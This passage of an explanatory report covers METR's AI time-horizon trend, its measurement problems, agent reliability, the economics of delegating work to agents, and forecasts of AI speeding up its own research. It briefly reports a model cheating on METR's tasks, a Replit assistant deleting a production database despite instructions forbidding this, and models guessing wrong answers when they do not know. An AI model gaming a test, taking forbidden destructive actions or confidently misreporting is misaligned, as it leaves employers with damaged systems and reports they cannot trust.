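That figure alone does not show that progress had accelerated, because the doubling time since 2023 was 165 days on the old tasks. Most of the 34-day difference probably comes from the change in tasks. The new suite lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised the one for GPT-5 by 55%, which made the trend line steeper. METR also changed the harness, but tests with both harnesses showed that this accounted for little of the difference. METR attributes the effect of the new tasks to a slightly different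 spread of difficulty, which arose because it had no rigid rule for choosing them.

The third release came in November 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports a doubling time of about 3.6 months. Public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

| Release | Tasks | Doubling time | Longest 50% horizon |
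|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 paper (later version) | 170 | 207 days, since 2019 | 110 minutes (o3) |
| Time Horizon 1.1, January 2026 | 228 | 131 days, since 2023 | 5 hours 20 minutes (Claude Opus 4.5) |
| November 2026 update | New, longer tasks | About 3.6 months | Up to 27 hours |

The table's rows differ in their tasks, and the first two cover different periods, so the drop in doubling time from seven months to 3.6 is not clear evidence of a steady acceleration. On the January suite, the doubling time since 2024 was already 89 days, which is shorter than 3.6 months. Growth since 2024 looks faster than the average since 2019 on both of the older suites, but it is much harder to tell from these figures whether growth sped up further during 2026.

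News reports sometimes confuse the releases. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of an article in MIT Technology Review, attributes a four-month doubling time to the original graph. The original figure was seven months, and four months is close to the January result. Estimates for individual models also vary. The paper gives o3 a horizon of 110 minutes, while METR's January comparison lists 94 minutes on the old tasks and 121 on the new ones.

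### Errors in the human times

Timing people on long tasks takes many hours of work. Having two people attempt each of 50 tasks of 32 hours would take 3,200 hours, more than the 2,529 hours of human attempts behind the whole original paper. In Time Horizon 1.1, METR increased the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31, but the number of those with a measured human time fell from six to five. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that 29% of tasks in the suite as a whole have an expert's estimate instead of a measured time.

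The LessWrong post *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) repeated METR's analysis but treated the human times as uncertain. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons would change by a factor of 2.3 if the human times were all wrong in the same direction by as much as people typically differ from one another.

The doubling time doesn't change if the estimates of task length are all wrong by the same factor. If every task takes half as long as METR believes, a 27-hour horizon shrinks to 13.5 hours and an old one-hour horizon to 30 minutes, but the interval between doublings stays the same. Similarly, Kwa and colleagues were more confident in the slope of the trend than in any single horizon because a sample of unusually easy or hard tasks shifts the estimates for all models together.

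Some errors make the horizons too low. A task's length is estimated only from successful human attempts, and in the two sets of longer tasks behind the original paper, people succeeded in only 286 of 558 attempts. Ignoring the failures makes these tasks look easier than they are. ErnestScribbler found that taking the failures into account raises the horizons by 28–47%.

An error that varies with task length does not cancel out, so it could undermine the trend. For example, the reanalysis could not rule out that stronger professionals had attempted the harder tasks, which would make the measured times for those tasks too short.

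When Kwa and colleagues applied their method to SWE-bench Verified, they found a doubling time of about 70 days, compared with 143 days for 2024 models on the researchers' own tasks. The human times for SWE-bench Verified are estimates for engineers who already know the code, and the researchers suspect that these understate how long outsiders need for the easy tasks. This would lower the horizons of weak models most and so steepen the trend line. If the researchers are right, faulty human times can halve the apparent doubling time while the graph still looks smooth.

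### Where the tasks run out

To estimate the task length at which an agent fails half the time, METR needs its test suite to include enough tasks the agent fails. Such tasks became scarce as models improved. In January 2026, the 95% interval for Claude Opus 4.5 ran from under three hours to about 12 hours. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives an estimate of about 12 hours for Opus 4.5's successor, Opus 4.6, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, does not take the specific number literally, because the suite was nearly saturated and the human times for the longest tasks were often guesses.

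By May, METR was warning that this suite gave unreliable estimates above 16 hours. In June, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not put an upper limit on the model's ability. That month, METR (2026) estimated 11.3 hours for GPT-5.6 Sol when it counted the model's cheating as failure, 71 hours when it discarded the cheating, and more than 270 hours when it counted the cheating as success. METR considered none of these estimates robust.

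The tasks added in November extend the scale, which makes a figure of 27 hours more credible than it would have been in the spring. The figure is still a statistical estimate that depends on human completion times for very long tasks. Newsroom America reports that the update includes tasks "estimated" to take people far longer than those in the original suite. If few people have completed the new tasks under timed conditions, the doubts about the older long tasks apply to them too.

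### The dispute over the graph

Much of the criticism is about what people infer from the graph. *Against the METR graph*, an article in the AI publication Transformer, describes researchers, engineers and businesspeople sharing it with the message that AI may soon replace a large proportion of knowledge workers. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has called it "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs". Critics object to that use for several reasons.

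One objection is to the scale. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that nobody can say whether AI is improving exponentially without a unit that always stands for the same amount of improvement, as a degree Celsius does for temperature. No measure of AI ability has one. Nguyen and Fithian, two statisticians at Berkeley, found an example of this problem in METR's data. They used the results of 26 models to estimate how hard each task is for AI, then compared the estimates with how long the tasks take humans. Between about two and 30 minutes, longer tasks are hardly any harder for AI. A rise in the horizon from three minutes to 30 is therefore a much smaller achievement than one from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases and look the same on the graph.

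Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that horizons have grown exponentially, and their alternative curve mainly changes the estimates for models with horizons of two to 15 minutes. But difficulty may not rise evenly with length on tasks longer than those in the suite. If difficulty barely rose between 20 and 100 hours, for example, a small improvement in a model could greatly lengthen its horizon, whereas a steep rise in difficulty would slow the horizon's growth.

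Lewis's point matters less for economic questions than for questions about intelligence. An employer who wants to know which tasks an agent can take over does not need a scale on which every step is an equal gain in ability. Task length in hours is useful to the employer if it predicts success on the work in question.

How well human time predicts an agent's success depends on the kind of work. It predicts success well overall on METR's software tasks, but Nguyen and Fithian mention two exceptions elsewhere. METR found only a weak relation on tasks that involve understanding videos, and Mertens and colleagues found the same across a broad range of economically relevant tasks. For such work, an agent may fail at a five-minute task and succeed at one that takes a person all day, so a single horizon is little help in deciding what to delegate. This seems the most damaging finding for anyone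 using the graph to predict effects on employment, because it concerns work outside software.

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) challenges the METR trend more directly, using figures that OpenAI and Google have published on how AI performs in their own work. Naam calculates that, at an 80% success rate, the trend implies horizons 33 times longer than OpenAI's internal figure for the same models and 41 times longer than Google's. However, Naam derived the longer horizons from the models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, not from METR's measurements of those models, so any error in the conversion would widen or narrow the gap.

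Naam's article also responds to other objections, including that Anthropic's models may be further ahead and that some tasks may be impossible. Impossible tasks could badly distort an 80% horizon, because if they made up more than a fifth of the requests in a company's records, no agent could reach 80% at any length. Even so, a gap of more than thirtyfold is hard to attribute to flaws in the comparison alone.

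METR concedes much of the criticism about levels but defends the trend. It warns on its results page that horizons across all economically valuable tasks probably range over several orders of magnitude, and that its own tasks are "cleaner" than real work. Kwa and colleagues rated their longer tasks on 16 signs of messiness, such as limited resources or an environment that changes while the agent works. Models did worse on the messier tasks than on clean ones of the same length, but improved at a similar rate on both. METR has also found similar exponential trends in other fields, from different starting points. If agents are behind on messy work but improving just as fast, the gap delays the economic effects by a fixed time.

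The evidence for this defence is limited, because a computer could score even the messier tasks. Kwa and colleagues say their checks do not rule out a much slower trend on the tasks that make up a software engineer's job. Naam reports that OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of the METR graph would suggest. A few months of results from one company are not conclusive, but a persistent difference in growth rates would weaken the economic argument more than a gap in levels, because the delay would keep growing.

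The November update also includes more open-ended tasks. The models are still weaker at those that depend on judgment than at coding. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who often criticises AI evaluations, told MIT Technology Review that he welcomed the change but that a fuller understanding would take much more work.

### A 27-hour horizon and a week's work

A horizon of 27 hours describes how difficult a task is for people, not how long an agent can work unsupervised. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The horizon also does not mean that an agent can replace 27 hours of an employee's time, even in software.

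The main reason is that the people who set METR's human times, though skilled, start without knowing the project. Kwa and colleagues tested the effect of this on a small set of issues from METR's own code. Outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the maintainers to fix them, and the agents' success rates fitted the contractors' times rather than the maintainers'. If the same ratio held for longer tasks, a job that takes an outsider 27 hours would take someone who knows the project between an hour and a half and five and a half hours. METR therefore compares its human times with those of a new employee or a freelancer.

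Most jobs also lack the complete instructions and automatic scoring of METR's tasks. A software engineer may have to find out what a customer wants, persuade a colleague to change a deadline, and then write code that others can maintain. METR reports that agents perform substantially worse when people judge the whole result, as the maintainers did with the SWE-bench patches, than when automatic tests score it.

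Finally, 27 hours of work are rarely a single 27-hour task. METR counts a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because many people could work on them in parallel. Similarly, a bookkeeper who spends 27 hours entering invoices at ten minutes each is doing about 160 short tasks. A longer horizon makes an agent little more useful for this work, since the obstacles are more likely to be access to the accounts, unusual invoices and the consequences of mistakes. A longer horizon matters far more for an engineer tracing a fault through a large system, where each repair exposes another problem and the next step depends on earlier attempts.

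## Error rates and when delegation pays

An agent that enters each of the bookkeeper's 160 invoices correctly 99% of the time has a 20% chance of finishing them all without a mistake. At 99.9% per invoice, the chance is 85%. Small differences in accuracy like this one often determine how much work an employer can hand over, and neither an average benchmark score nor a 50% time horizon is a good guide to them.

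### How errors add up

If an agent gets each step of a task right with probability p, its errors are independent, and it cannot repair them, it completes an n-step task with probability pⁿ. On a 100-step task, it succeeds 37% of the time if it gets each step right 99% of the time, and about 90% of the time if it gets each step right 99.9% of the time. On a test of single steps, this improvement would be less than one percentage point, but it would cut the failure rate on the whole task from 63% to about 10%.

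The same arithmetic links error rates to task length. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time has an even chance of completing about 69 steps without an error, and at 99.9% that rises to about 693. Cutting the error rate to a tenth lets an agent complete tasks about ten times as long with the same chance of success, so time horizons can grow rapidly even while scores on short questions barely change.

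These odds improve if the agent can correct its own mistakes. An agent that errs on 1% of steps but notices and repairs nine out of ten mistakes has an effective error rate of 0.1%, so it would complete the 100-step task about 90% of the time.

The formula also assumes that a step is no harder in a long task than in a short one. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, tested this with chains of simple calculations, each of which used the previous result. The 24-step version of every chain was identical to the first half of its 48-step version. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when the chain ended there, but in 573 of 800 when it continued to 48. A second small model, gpt-oss-20b, did 31.5 percentage points worse on the first 48 steps when the chain had 96. Much of the drop seems to come from the longer lists of numbers in the prompt.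 The task is artificial, and the size of the effect may be quite different for leading agents on office work. Still, the result suggests that pⁿ can overestimate success on long tasks when p comes from short tests.

### The half-life model

Most real work does not divide into equal, countable steps, so Toby Ord of the University of Oxford measures tasks in minutes of human working time. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (Ord, 2025) assumes that an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of a task.

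If λ is the failure rate per minute, the chance of getting through t minutes without a failure is S(t) = e^(−λt). The 50% horizon h is the length at which this chance equals one half, so λ = ln 2 / h. Substituting that into the first formula gives

S(t) = 2^(−t/h)

Ord calls h the agent's half-life because radioactive decay follows the same formula. An agent with a half-life of one hour completes half of its one-hour tasks, a quarter of its two-hour tasks and about 6% of its four-hour tasks. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. An agent that can do a day's work is therefore less likely to complete a two-day task. If it has a 50% chance of completing each day's part, it has a 25% chance of completing both.

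The model also gives the horizon for any other success rate p as t = h × log₂(1/p). The 80% horizon is 0.32 of the 50% horizon, the 90% horizon is 0.15 of it, and the 99% horizon is about 1/69 of it. If METR's longest current horizon of 27 hours followed this pattern, the same agent would reach 80% success on tasks of up to about 8 hours 40 minutes, but 99% only on tasks of up to 23 minutes.

Under the model, halving the failure rate doubles all these horizons. The limited evidence is consistent with this. Kwa and colleagues found almost the same doubling time for 80% horizons (204 days) as for 50% horizons. If the pattern holds, an employer who needs a higher success rate would have to wait a fixed additional time. Going from 50% to 99% success on tasks of a given length takes about 6.1 doublings. That would take more than three and a half years if horizons double every seven months, and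 just under two years at the 3.6-month pace METR reported in November.

Ord found that the half-life curve fitted METR's data about as well as METR's own logistic curve, although it has one parameter instead of two. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model at the time, the 80% horizon was 15 minutes and the 50% horizon was 59 minutes. The ratio between them, 0.25, was close enough to the 0.32 that the half-life curve predicts, given how noisy the measurement was.

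### The misfit on GPT-5

For GPT-5, METR measured a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes, a ratio of 0.18. The half-life model predicts an 80% horizon of 44 minutes. On a 25-minute task, it predicts that GPT-5 will fail 12% of the time, but METR's figure is 20%. GPT-5's ratio is not unusual, since Kwa and colleagues' paper reports a four- to sixfold gap between the two horizons, which corresponds to ratios of 0.17 to 0.25.

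Agents thus do worse on short tasks than the half-life model predicts, and better on long ones. In a reanalysis of METR's data, Hamilton (2026) replaced the half-life curve with a Weibull curve, S(t) = 2^(−(t/h)^κ), in which an extra parameter, κ, lets the failure rate change. The curve is the same as the half-life model when κ is 1, but when κ is lower, the failure rate appears to fall as the task goes on. Hamilton estimated κ at between 0.6 and 0.9 for leading models and about 0.37 for people. GPT-5's two horizons imply about 0.67. The reanalysis persuaded Ord that AI agents "probably don't have a constant hazard rate".

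The choice of curve matters most for very high success rates. The table shows what three curves imply for GPT-5. All three pass through its 50% horizon, and the last two also pass through its 80% horizon.

| Curve | 80% horizon | 99% horizon | Success on a nine-hour task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half-life | 44 minutes | 2 minutes | 7% |
| Weibull (κ = 0.67) | 25 minutes | 14 seconds | 18% |
| Logistic (METR's method) | 25 minutes | 29 seconds | 25% |

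The three estimates of the 99% horizon differ by a factor of eight, and METR has too few very short tasks to show which is right. All three could be too long. Hamilton objects that the logistic curve's error rate approaches zero as tasks get shorter, whereas real systems make some random errors however easy the task. An agent that fails 2% of the time at every task length never reaches 99% reliability, so it has no 99% horizon.

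Zhao shows that a mixture of easy and hard tasks produces the same curve as the Weibull fit, so the fit does not establish that an agent becomes less likely to fail the longer it has worked. Suppose an agent has a 90% chance of getting through each hour of one kind of task and a 10% chance for another kind, and meets both equally often. It completes 50% of its one-hour tasks. On two-hour tasks it averages 41%, where the half-life model predicts 25%, and on half-hour tasks it averages 63% instead of 71%. GPT-5 shows the same pattern, but in this example the failure rate is constant within each task. Ord had mentioned this possibility in a footnote to the original paper.

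Repeated runs suggest that tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. Zhao reports that Nguyen and Fithian found that 83% of METR's sets of repeated runs were all successes or all failures, compared with about 60% if the runs had been independent. In another analysis that Zhao cites, the horizon for one success was 2.3 to 2.4 times as long as the horizon for four in a row. Under the half-life model, it would be four times as long if all tasks of the same length were equally hard. Within Zhao's statistical framework, these results would even fit a failure rate that rises during a task, but only if the early steps of long tasks were as easy as the same steps in short ones, and in Zhao's own experiments they were harder.

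### What a failure costs

Whether a given success rate is good enough depends on the price of finding and repairing the failures. Suppose a person can do a task at a cost of H. Alternatively, an agent attempts it at a cost of a, someone checks the result at a cost of v, and the person does the whole task after all if the agent has failed. With a success rate of p, the expected cost of delegating is

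a + v + (1 − p)H

This is less than H when a + v < pH, which means the run and the check together must cost less than the human work the agent is expected to save.

Suppose a task costs $400 by hand and $10 by agent, the agent succeeds 50% of the time, and failures are redone by hand. If checking the agent's work costs $50, delegating costs $10 + $50 + $200 = $260 on average, a saving of $140. If the check costs $250 because the reviewer has to repeat much of the analysis, the total rises to $460, and the employer would do better to have the task done by hand, even though the agent is just as capable. Delegation saves money at any success rate above 15% with the $50 check, but only above 65% with the $250 check.

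The average cost of $260 assumes that the checker catches every failure. If 10% of failures go unnoticed and each causes a $5,000 loss, 5% of all tasks end in such a loss, because half of the attempts fail. This adds $250 to the average cost. Nobody redoes those tasks, which lowers the average by $20. The average cost is then $490, more than the $400 for doing the job by hand.

The table shows how high the success rate must be before delegation pays, with H = $400 and a = $10 throughout.

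| Checking | Loss from an unnoticed failure | Success rate needed |
|---|---|---|
| $50, catches every failure | – | 15% |
| $250, catches every failure | – | 65% |
| $50, misses 10% of failures | $5,000 | 60% |
| None | $5,000 | 92% |
| None | $39,000 | 99% |

These figures understate the case for delegating to the agent in two ways. The person may be able to reuse work from a failed attempt, and people also make mistakes that nobody notices. If an employee makes a $5,000 mistake on 1% of tasks, the expected cost of doing the job by hand is $450, including $50 for those mistakes. However, the formula also omits the cost of delay when a failed run holds up work that has a deadline.

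Under the half-life model, the formula makes the longest task worth delegating depend on costs, so the 50% horizon has no special economic importance. If the run and the check together cost 15% of the human price at every task length, delegation pays on tasks up to 2.7 times as long as the 50% horizon. If they cost 65%, the limit is 0.62 times the horizon. An agent with a two-hour horizon would therefore be worth using on tasks of up to about five and a half hours in the first case and an hour and a quarter in the second. *The Half-Life Tax*, an interactive online model, makes a related comparison between human costs and the agent's cost per successful result.

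### Work that tolerates failure

A 50% success rate is enough when checking is cheap and thorough and a failed attempt does no harm. Examples include fixing a bug that a good test suite covers, finding a document that matches a precise description, or writing a script whose totals must agree with known figures. The agent can also retry such tasks before a person steps in. If each attempt costs $10, an automatic check costs $1, and each attempt has an independent 50% chance of success, the employer pays for two attempts on average, or $22 instead of $400. METR's repeated runs show that real attempts are less independent, so the agent will keep failing on some tasks.

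Success rates of 99% or more become necessary when nobody checks each result, or when a single mistake can do serious damage. Examples include paying suppliers, changing patients' medication records, filing documents before a legal deadline and working unattended on a live database. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) mentions a Replit AI assistant that deleted a production database although its instructions forbade this. Some industries need far more than 99%. The strictest level of an international standard for safety systems requires a probability of dangerous failure below 1 in 100,000.

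A lot of office work lies between these extremes, and how an employer organises it can change the success rate it needs. Rabanser and colleagues note that an agent with a 90% success rate may be a useful assistant but unacceptable if it acts alone. Programmers widely adopted coding assistants that still made many errors, because a person reviewed the code before it took effect. Employers can arrange similar review elsewhere, for example by having an agent prepare payments that an accountant releases. This reduces the risk but takes up the accountant's time, which increases v.

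### Consistency over repeated runs

An average success rate of 50% can come from an agent that always solves the same half of its tasks, or from one that solves every task half the time. An employer can delegate that half to the first agent without checking the results, but would have to check everything the second agent does. Researchers distinguish the two by running each task many times. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026), for instance, sorts tasks into those that an agent solves on every run, on some runs and on none.

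Rabanser and colleagues asked whether such consistency has kept pace with accuracy. They tested 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on the 165 tasks of GAIA, which tests general assistants, and on 26 checked customer-service tasks from τ-bench. They ran each agent five times on every task, also tested it with reworded instructions and simulated technical faults, and asked it to state how confident it was in its result. Over 24 months of releases, a combined reliability score rose only slightly, with moderate gains on τ-bench and almost none on GAIA. Agents handled technical faults well but often did worse when the researchers just rephrased the request.

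The consistency score for each task is (2p − 1)², where p is the share of successful runs, so an agent scores 1 if it always succeeds and also if it always fails. An agent that improves from no successes to four out of five on a task falls from 1 to 0.36, although most employers would prefer the improved agent. Newer models can therefore score low on consistency partly because they succeed at some tasks that older models never solved. The result still shows that agents have progressed only from never to sometimes succeeding on many tasks, which is little use unless their work is checked.

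A stricter and more practical measure is an agent's chance of succeeding on every run of a task, and the most recent evidence on this is more encouraging. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) reports results for agents that attempted each of 507 tasks in simulated business systems 20 times. GPT-5.2 succeeded on 46% of its runs, but its estimated chance of 20 successes in a row, averaged over the tasks, was only 12%. For GPT-6 Astra, the figures were 58% and 47%. At least on this benchmark, reliability improved much more than the average success rate.

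GPT-6 Astra is newer than any model in Rabanser and colleagues' study, so the two results may describe different periods. The improvement is also uneven across developers. Kimi-K3, a Chinese model, solved 94% of the tasks at least once in 20 attempts, the highest share of any model, but it solved 18% of them 20 times in a row. Kimi-K3 might be the best choice for a company that can check results automatically at low cost, since the company could run the model repeatedly and keep the attempt that passes. Astra would be much safer for unattended work, even though four other models had higher average scores.

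Delegation also requires less checking if an agent can identify its doubtful results, because people can then review only those. Rabanser and colleagues found that newer models' stated confidence matches their success rates better on average. But an agent that states 70% confidence on every task and succeeds on 70% of them is perfectly calibrated, and its confidence still doesn't help a reviewer decide which results to check. On τ-bench, newer models were generally better at giving successes higher confidence than failures. On GAIA, they did not noticeably improve at this, and some of the newest models got worse.

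### Guessing when the answer is unknown

An agent that lacks a fact, such as the correct tax code for an invoice, can stop and ask or it can guess. If it stops, the failure is visible and the employer pays for the task to be done by hand. A wrong guess may go unnoticed. In the earlier example, reducing the share of failures that go unnoticed from 10% to 1% would lower the average cost of delegating from $490 to $283. If that share stayed at 10%, the agent's success rate would have to rise from 50% to 74% to save as much.

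Artificial Analysis measures guessing with a test of factual knowledge in fields including business, law, health and software engineering. Its *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines the "hallucination rate" as the number of wrong answers divided by all responses that were not correct, including partial answers and refusals. GPT-6.2 Astra has a rate of 59%, according to its *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), and Gemini 4 Argon has a rate of 4%.

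A rate of 59% means that a model gives wrong answers to 59% of the questions it doesn't answer correctly, which include any it leaves unanswered. If it answers 70 of 100 questions correctly, it gives about 18 wrong answers among the other 30. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reports an accuracy of 58% and a rate of 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon, so that model answers fewer than 5 questions in 100 wrongly.

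A model that rarely answers wrongly when it lacks the right answer can also know less. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) reports that, on an older version of the questions, GPT-6 Astra answered 63% correctly and Argon 50%. Of the questions they did not answer correctly, Astra gave wrong answers to 51% and Argon to 15%. Per 100 questions, Astra gave 13 more correct answers than Argon and about 11 more wrong ones. The firm's net score, which subtracts wrong answers from correct ones and so weights them equally, was almost the same for both (43 and 42). Argon is clearly the better choice where a wrong answer does ten times as much harm as a correct one does good, and Astra is where a user can spot errors at a glance.

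Hallucination rates depend heavily on how they are defined. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI's launch page for GPT-6 Astra first gave a rate of 4.2% and, hours later, 2%. Neither figure is comparable to Artificial Analysis's 51%, which is based on a different measure.

Guessing has not declined steadily as models have become more capable. In April 2026, GPT-5.5 had the highest accuracy of any model, at 57%, but a guessing rate of 86%, according to Artificial Analysis (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol's rate was 92%. GPT-6 Astra then had a rate of 51%, with only a modest gain in accuracy, and Artificial Analysis (2026) attributes most of its better net score to the lower guessing rate. In October the firm removed questions that had become too easy and added new ones, so rates before and after that month are not strictly comparable. On the new questions, GPT-6 Astra's rate was 50%. Its successor, GPT-6.2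 Astra, scored five points higher on the firm's general ability index but guessed more often.

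## Forecasts that extend the trend

Forecasters often project time horizons, partly because these have grown much more regularly than hallucination rates have changed. *Interpreting the METR Time Horizons Post* gives another reason, which is that a scale in hours has no maximum score. Nobody can forecast how the models of 2035 will score on an ordinary benchmark, because tests hard enough to challenge them do not exist yet.

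### From a growth curve to a date

To turn a trend into a forecast, a forecaster chooses a measure, fits a growth curve to past results and picks a threshold, the value at which something important is supposed to happen. The date then follows by arithmetic. If the horizon is h₀ today and doubles every d months, after m months it will be

h(m) = h₀ × 2^(m/d)

and it will reach a threshold H after

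m = d × log₂(H / h₀)

Kinniment and colleagues reported a horizon of 27 hours in November 2026. A year later, the horizon would be about 270 hours at their doubling time of 3.6 months, or about 90 hours at the seven-month doubling time of METR's original paper. Agents would then have an even chance of completing tasks that take a person almost seven working weeks at the faster pace, or just over two at the slower one. After two years, the horizons would be about 2,700 and 290 hours, and the ratio between the two forecasts would have grown from about three to about nine.

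Requiring 80% success makes every date later. If the 80% horizon is a fifth of the 50% horizon, which is the middle of the range that Kwa and colleagues found, an agent with a 50% horizon of 27 hours has an 80% horizon of 5.4 hours. A fivefold increase takes 2.3 doublings, or about eight months at the faster pace and 16 at the slower one. The table shows how many months after November 2026 the horizon would reach a working week (40 hours), a working month (167 hours) and a working year (2,000 hours).

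| Threshold | 50% success, doubling in 3.6 months | 80% success, doubling in 3.6 months | 50% success, doubling in 7 months | 80% success, doubling in 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Week | 2 | 10 | 4 | 20 |
| Month | 9 | 18 | 18 | 35 |
| Year | 22 | 31 | 43 | 60 |

Agents would thus reach month-long tasks between September 2027 and October 2029. The fast trend with a required success rate of 80% gives the same date as the slow trend with a required rate of 50%.

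An error in the starting value matters less. METR (2026) reports that its error bars have historically been about a factor of two in each direction, although they have been wider for recent models. If the true horizon today is half of 27 hours, every date in the table shifts one doubling time later.

Choosing the threshold is harder. The AI Futures Project forecasts when AI companies will have an "automated coder", an AI that the leading company would rather keep than its human software engineers. The group first estimated this date from time horizons. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) write that this method has "huge weaknesses", one of which is that nobody knows what horizon an automated coder would need, or whether any finite horizon would be enough.

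Ajeya Cotra, on the blog Planned Obsolescence (2026), gives a reason the threshold may be fairly low. Several people can't usefully share the debugging of one failing test, but they can simultaneously build different parts of a month-long project, such as a checkout page and an inventory panel. If most long projects are bundles of shorter ones, agents that consistently complete 80-hour tasks could make progress on projects of any size. Cotra doubts that this will fully work, because splitting a six-month project that cleanly might itself be a two-month task. Raising the threshold from 80 hours to two months adds two doublings, or seven to 14 months.

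Since August, the AI Futures Project has given most weight to a different measure, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers at AI companies. In its simplest model, this factor minus one grows exponentially. Daniel Kokotajlo's median estimates are 2 for the present speed-up, five months for the doubling time and 20 for the threshold. The factor minus one must then grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings and puts the date at about May 2028. The present speed-up is disputed, however. Using 1.2, the top of the range found in a METR study, moves the date to about May 2029, while using 4, the average in a survey of Anthropic's own staff, moves it to about September 2027.

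### Reasons to expect continued or faster growth

Steady growth is easiest to sustain if its inputs keep growing. Brendan Halstead, a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, wrote in August that planned spending on computing power had made him more optimistic about growth than he had been in December. Reinforcement learning is another source of progress and, according to Newsroom America, has driven the gains in coding and mathematics.

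The main argument for faster growth is that AI now helps to build AI. The best evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR spent 11 weeks examining the company's internal data and interviewing employees, according to 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news report on the assessment. METR found that the scores of Anthropic's models on a combined index of tests had risen by about 15 points a year before October 2025 and by about 29 points a year since, which is 1.9 times the earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

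METR guessed that by October 2026 perhaps 80% of the extra speed came from AI. Eighty percent of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7, which gives a pace about 1.7 times the historical one. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) attributes this 1.7 figure to AI.

Outsiders cannot check much of this, because Anthropic, which had the right to remove confidential information, removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. For example, METR concluded that changes in the growth of training compute could not explain the acceleration, but the public version omits the supporting evidence. Most tests in the index have clear goals and checkable results, so the doubled pace may not apply to other kinds of work.

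Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, explains how such an acceleration could reinforce itself. A better model can do more research work, which adds to the total research effort and so helps produce a still better model. The loop speeds up only if each round improves the model enough to make the next round faster.

Some economists expect extra research labour to achieve little unless the computing power for experiments grows with it. Davidson thinks that a doubling of speed already rules out strong versions of this view. But a shortage of computing power could slow progress later, and some new algorithms may show their benefits only in larger training runs. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, puts more weight on METR's finding that no bottleneck is in sight, and warns that AI systems able to improve themselves without human help may be less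 than a year away. Davidson accepts that full automation of AI research now looks closer, but considers a runaway acceleration afterwards "far from inevitable".

### Reasons to expect a slowdown

Spending cannot grow exponentially forever. A budget that triples every year is 27 times as large after three years, and even very rich companies cannot repeat that increase many times. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), the AI Futures Project expected growth in training compute and research staff to slow. Accounting for this slowdown moved one of its projections for the start of full coding automation from late 2027 to mid-2028.

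Reinforcement learning may also have temporarily sped up the trend. Suppose a developer raises the share of its training compute used for reinforcement learning from 1% to 50%. This increases reinforcement learning compute fiftyfold without a larger budget, but the developer can do it only once. After that, reinforcement learning compute can grow only as fast as the budget. If this happened after 2024, extending recent doubling times far ahead would overestimate progress.

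Another limit is that some work is hard to check. Newsroom America reports that reinforcement learning is harder to apply where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm, as in choosing a new research direction. In METR's November tests, models designed new AI evaluations, but METR's staff considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. If AI research depends on this kind of judgment, models' weakness at it could limit how much AI speeds up its own development, even if agents write all the code. Eli Lifland, a co-author of the August update, also expects a shortage of good training data to delay progress somewhat, at least where AI-generated data is a poor substitute.

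Long tasks are also scarce. A shortage of test tasks only makes the growth of time horizons harder to see, but a shortage of training tasks might slow it. Someone has to devise a 200-hour task and a way to grade it, and the agent may take thousands of steps before it learns whether it succeeded, so each reward takes far more work and computation to produce than the reward for a short problem.

The case for fast growth is strongest for checkable work, where most of the evidence for it comes from. For work that depends on judgment, the reasons to expect slower growth seem stronger. Naam's comparison with company data also suggests that forecasters should not extend a trend from clean tasks to ordinary work.

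### Whether the ability or the scale is exponential

The objection that no scale of AI ability has equal units applies to this whole dispute over growth rates. Lewis illustrates this with the two best-known graphs. Progress looks like a fairly straight line on the Epoch Capabilities Index and like an explosion on a graph of time horizons in hours, but Lewis considers the two essentially the same picture drawn on different scales.

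METR's data can show either linear or exponential progress, depending on the measure. Lewis found that each additional six percentage points of tasks solved corresponds to roughly one doubling of the time horizon. A model family that goes from solving 50% of the tasks to 68% in three equal steps therefore increases its horizon about eightfold. The data do not show whether its ability grew by equal steps or doubled three times.

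Treating hours as a direct measure of ability also has the odd implication that the update from Claude Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 was a greater advance than all previous progress in AI. In the figures Lewis uses, the horizon rose from 293 minutes to 719, and that gain of 426 minutes is larger than the whole horizon of Opus 4.5.

Lewis suggests that the exponential trend may arise because the time a person needs for a task rises steeply as the task gets harder for them. An adult who knows the multiplication tables answers 7 × 8 at once, but might need weeks with textbooks to solve an exam question that a doctoral student in mathematics could solve far sooner. Few people would conclude from this that the student is hundreds of times better at mathematics. If human times generally rise this way, steady improvement in AI would appear as exponential growth in the length of tasks it can do, measured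 in human hours.

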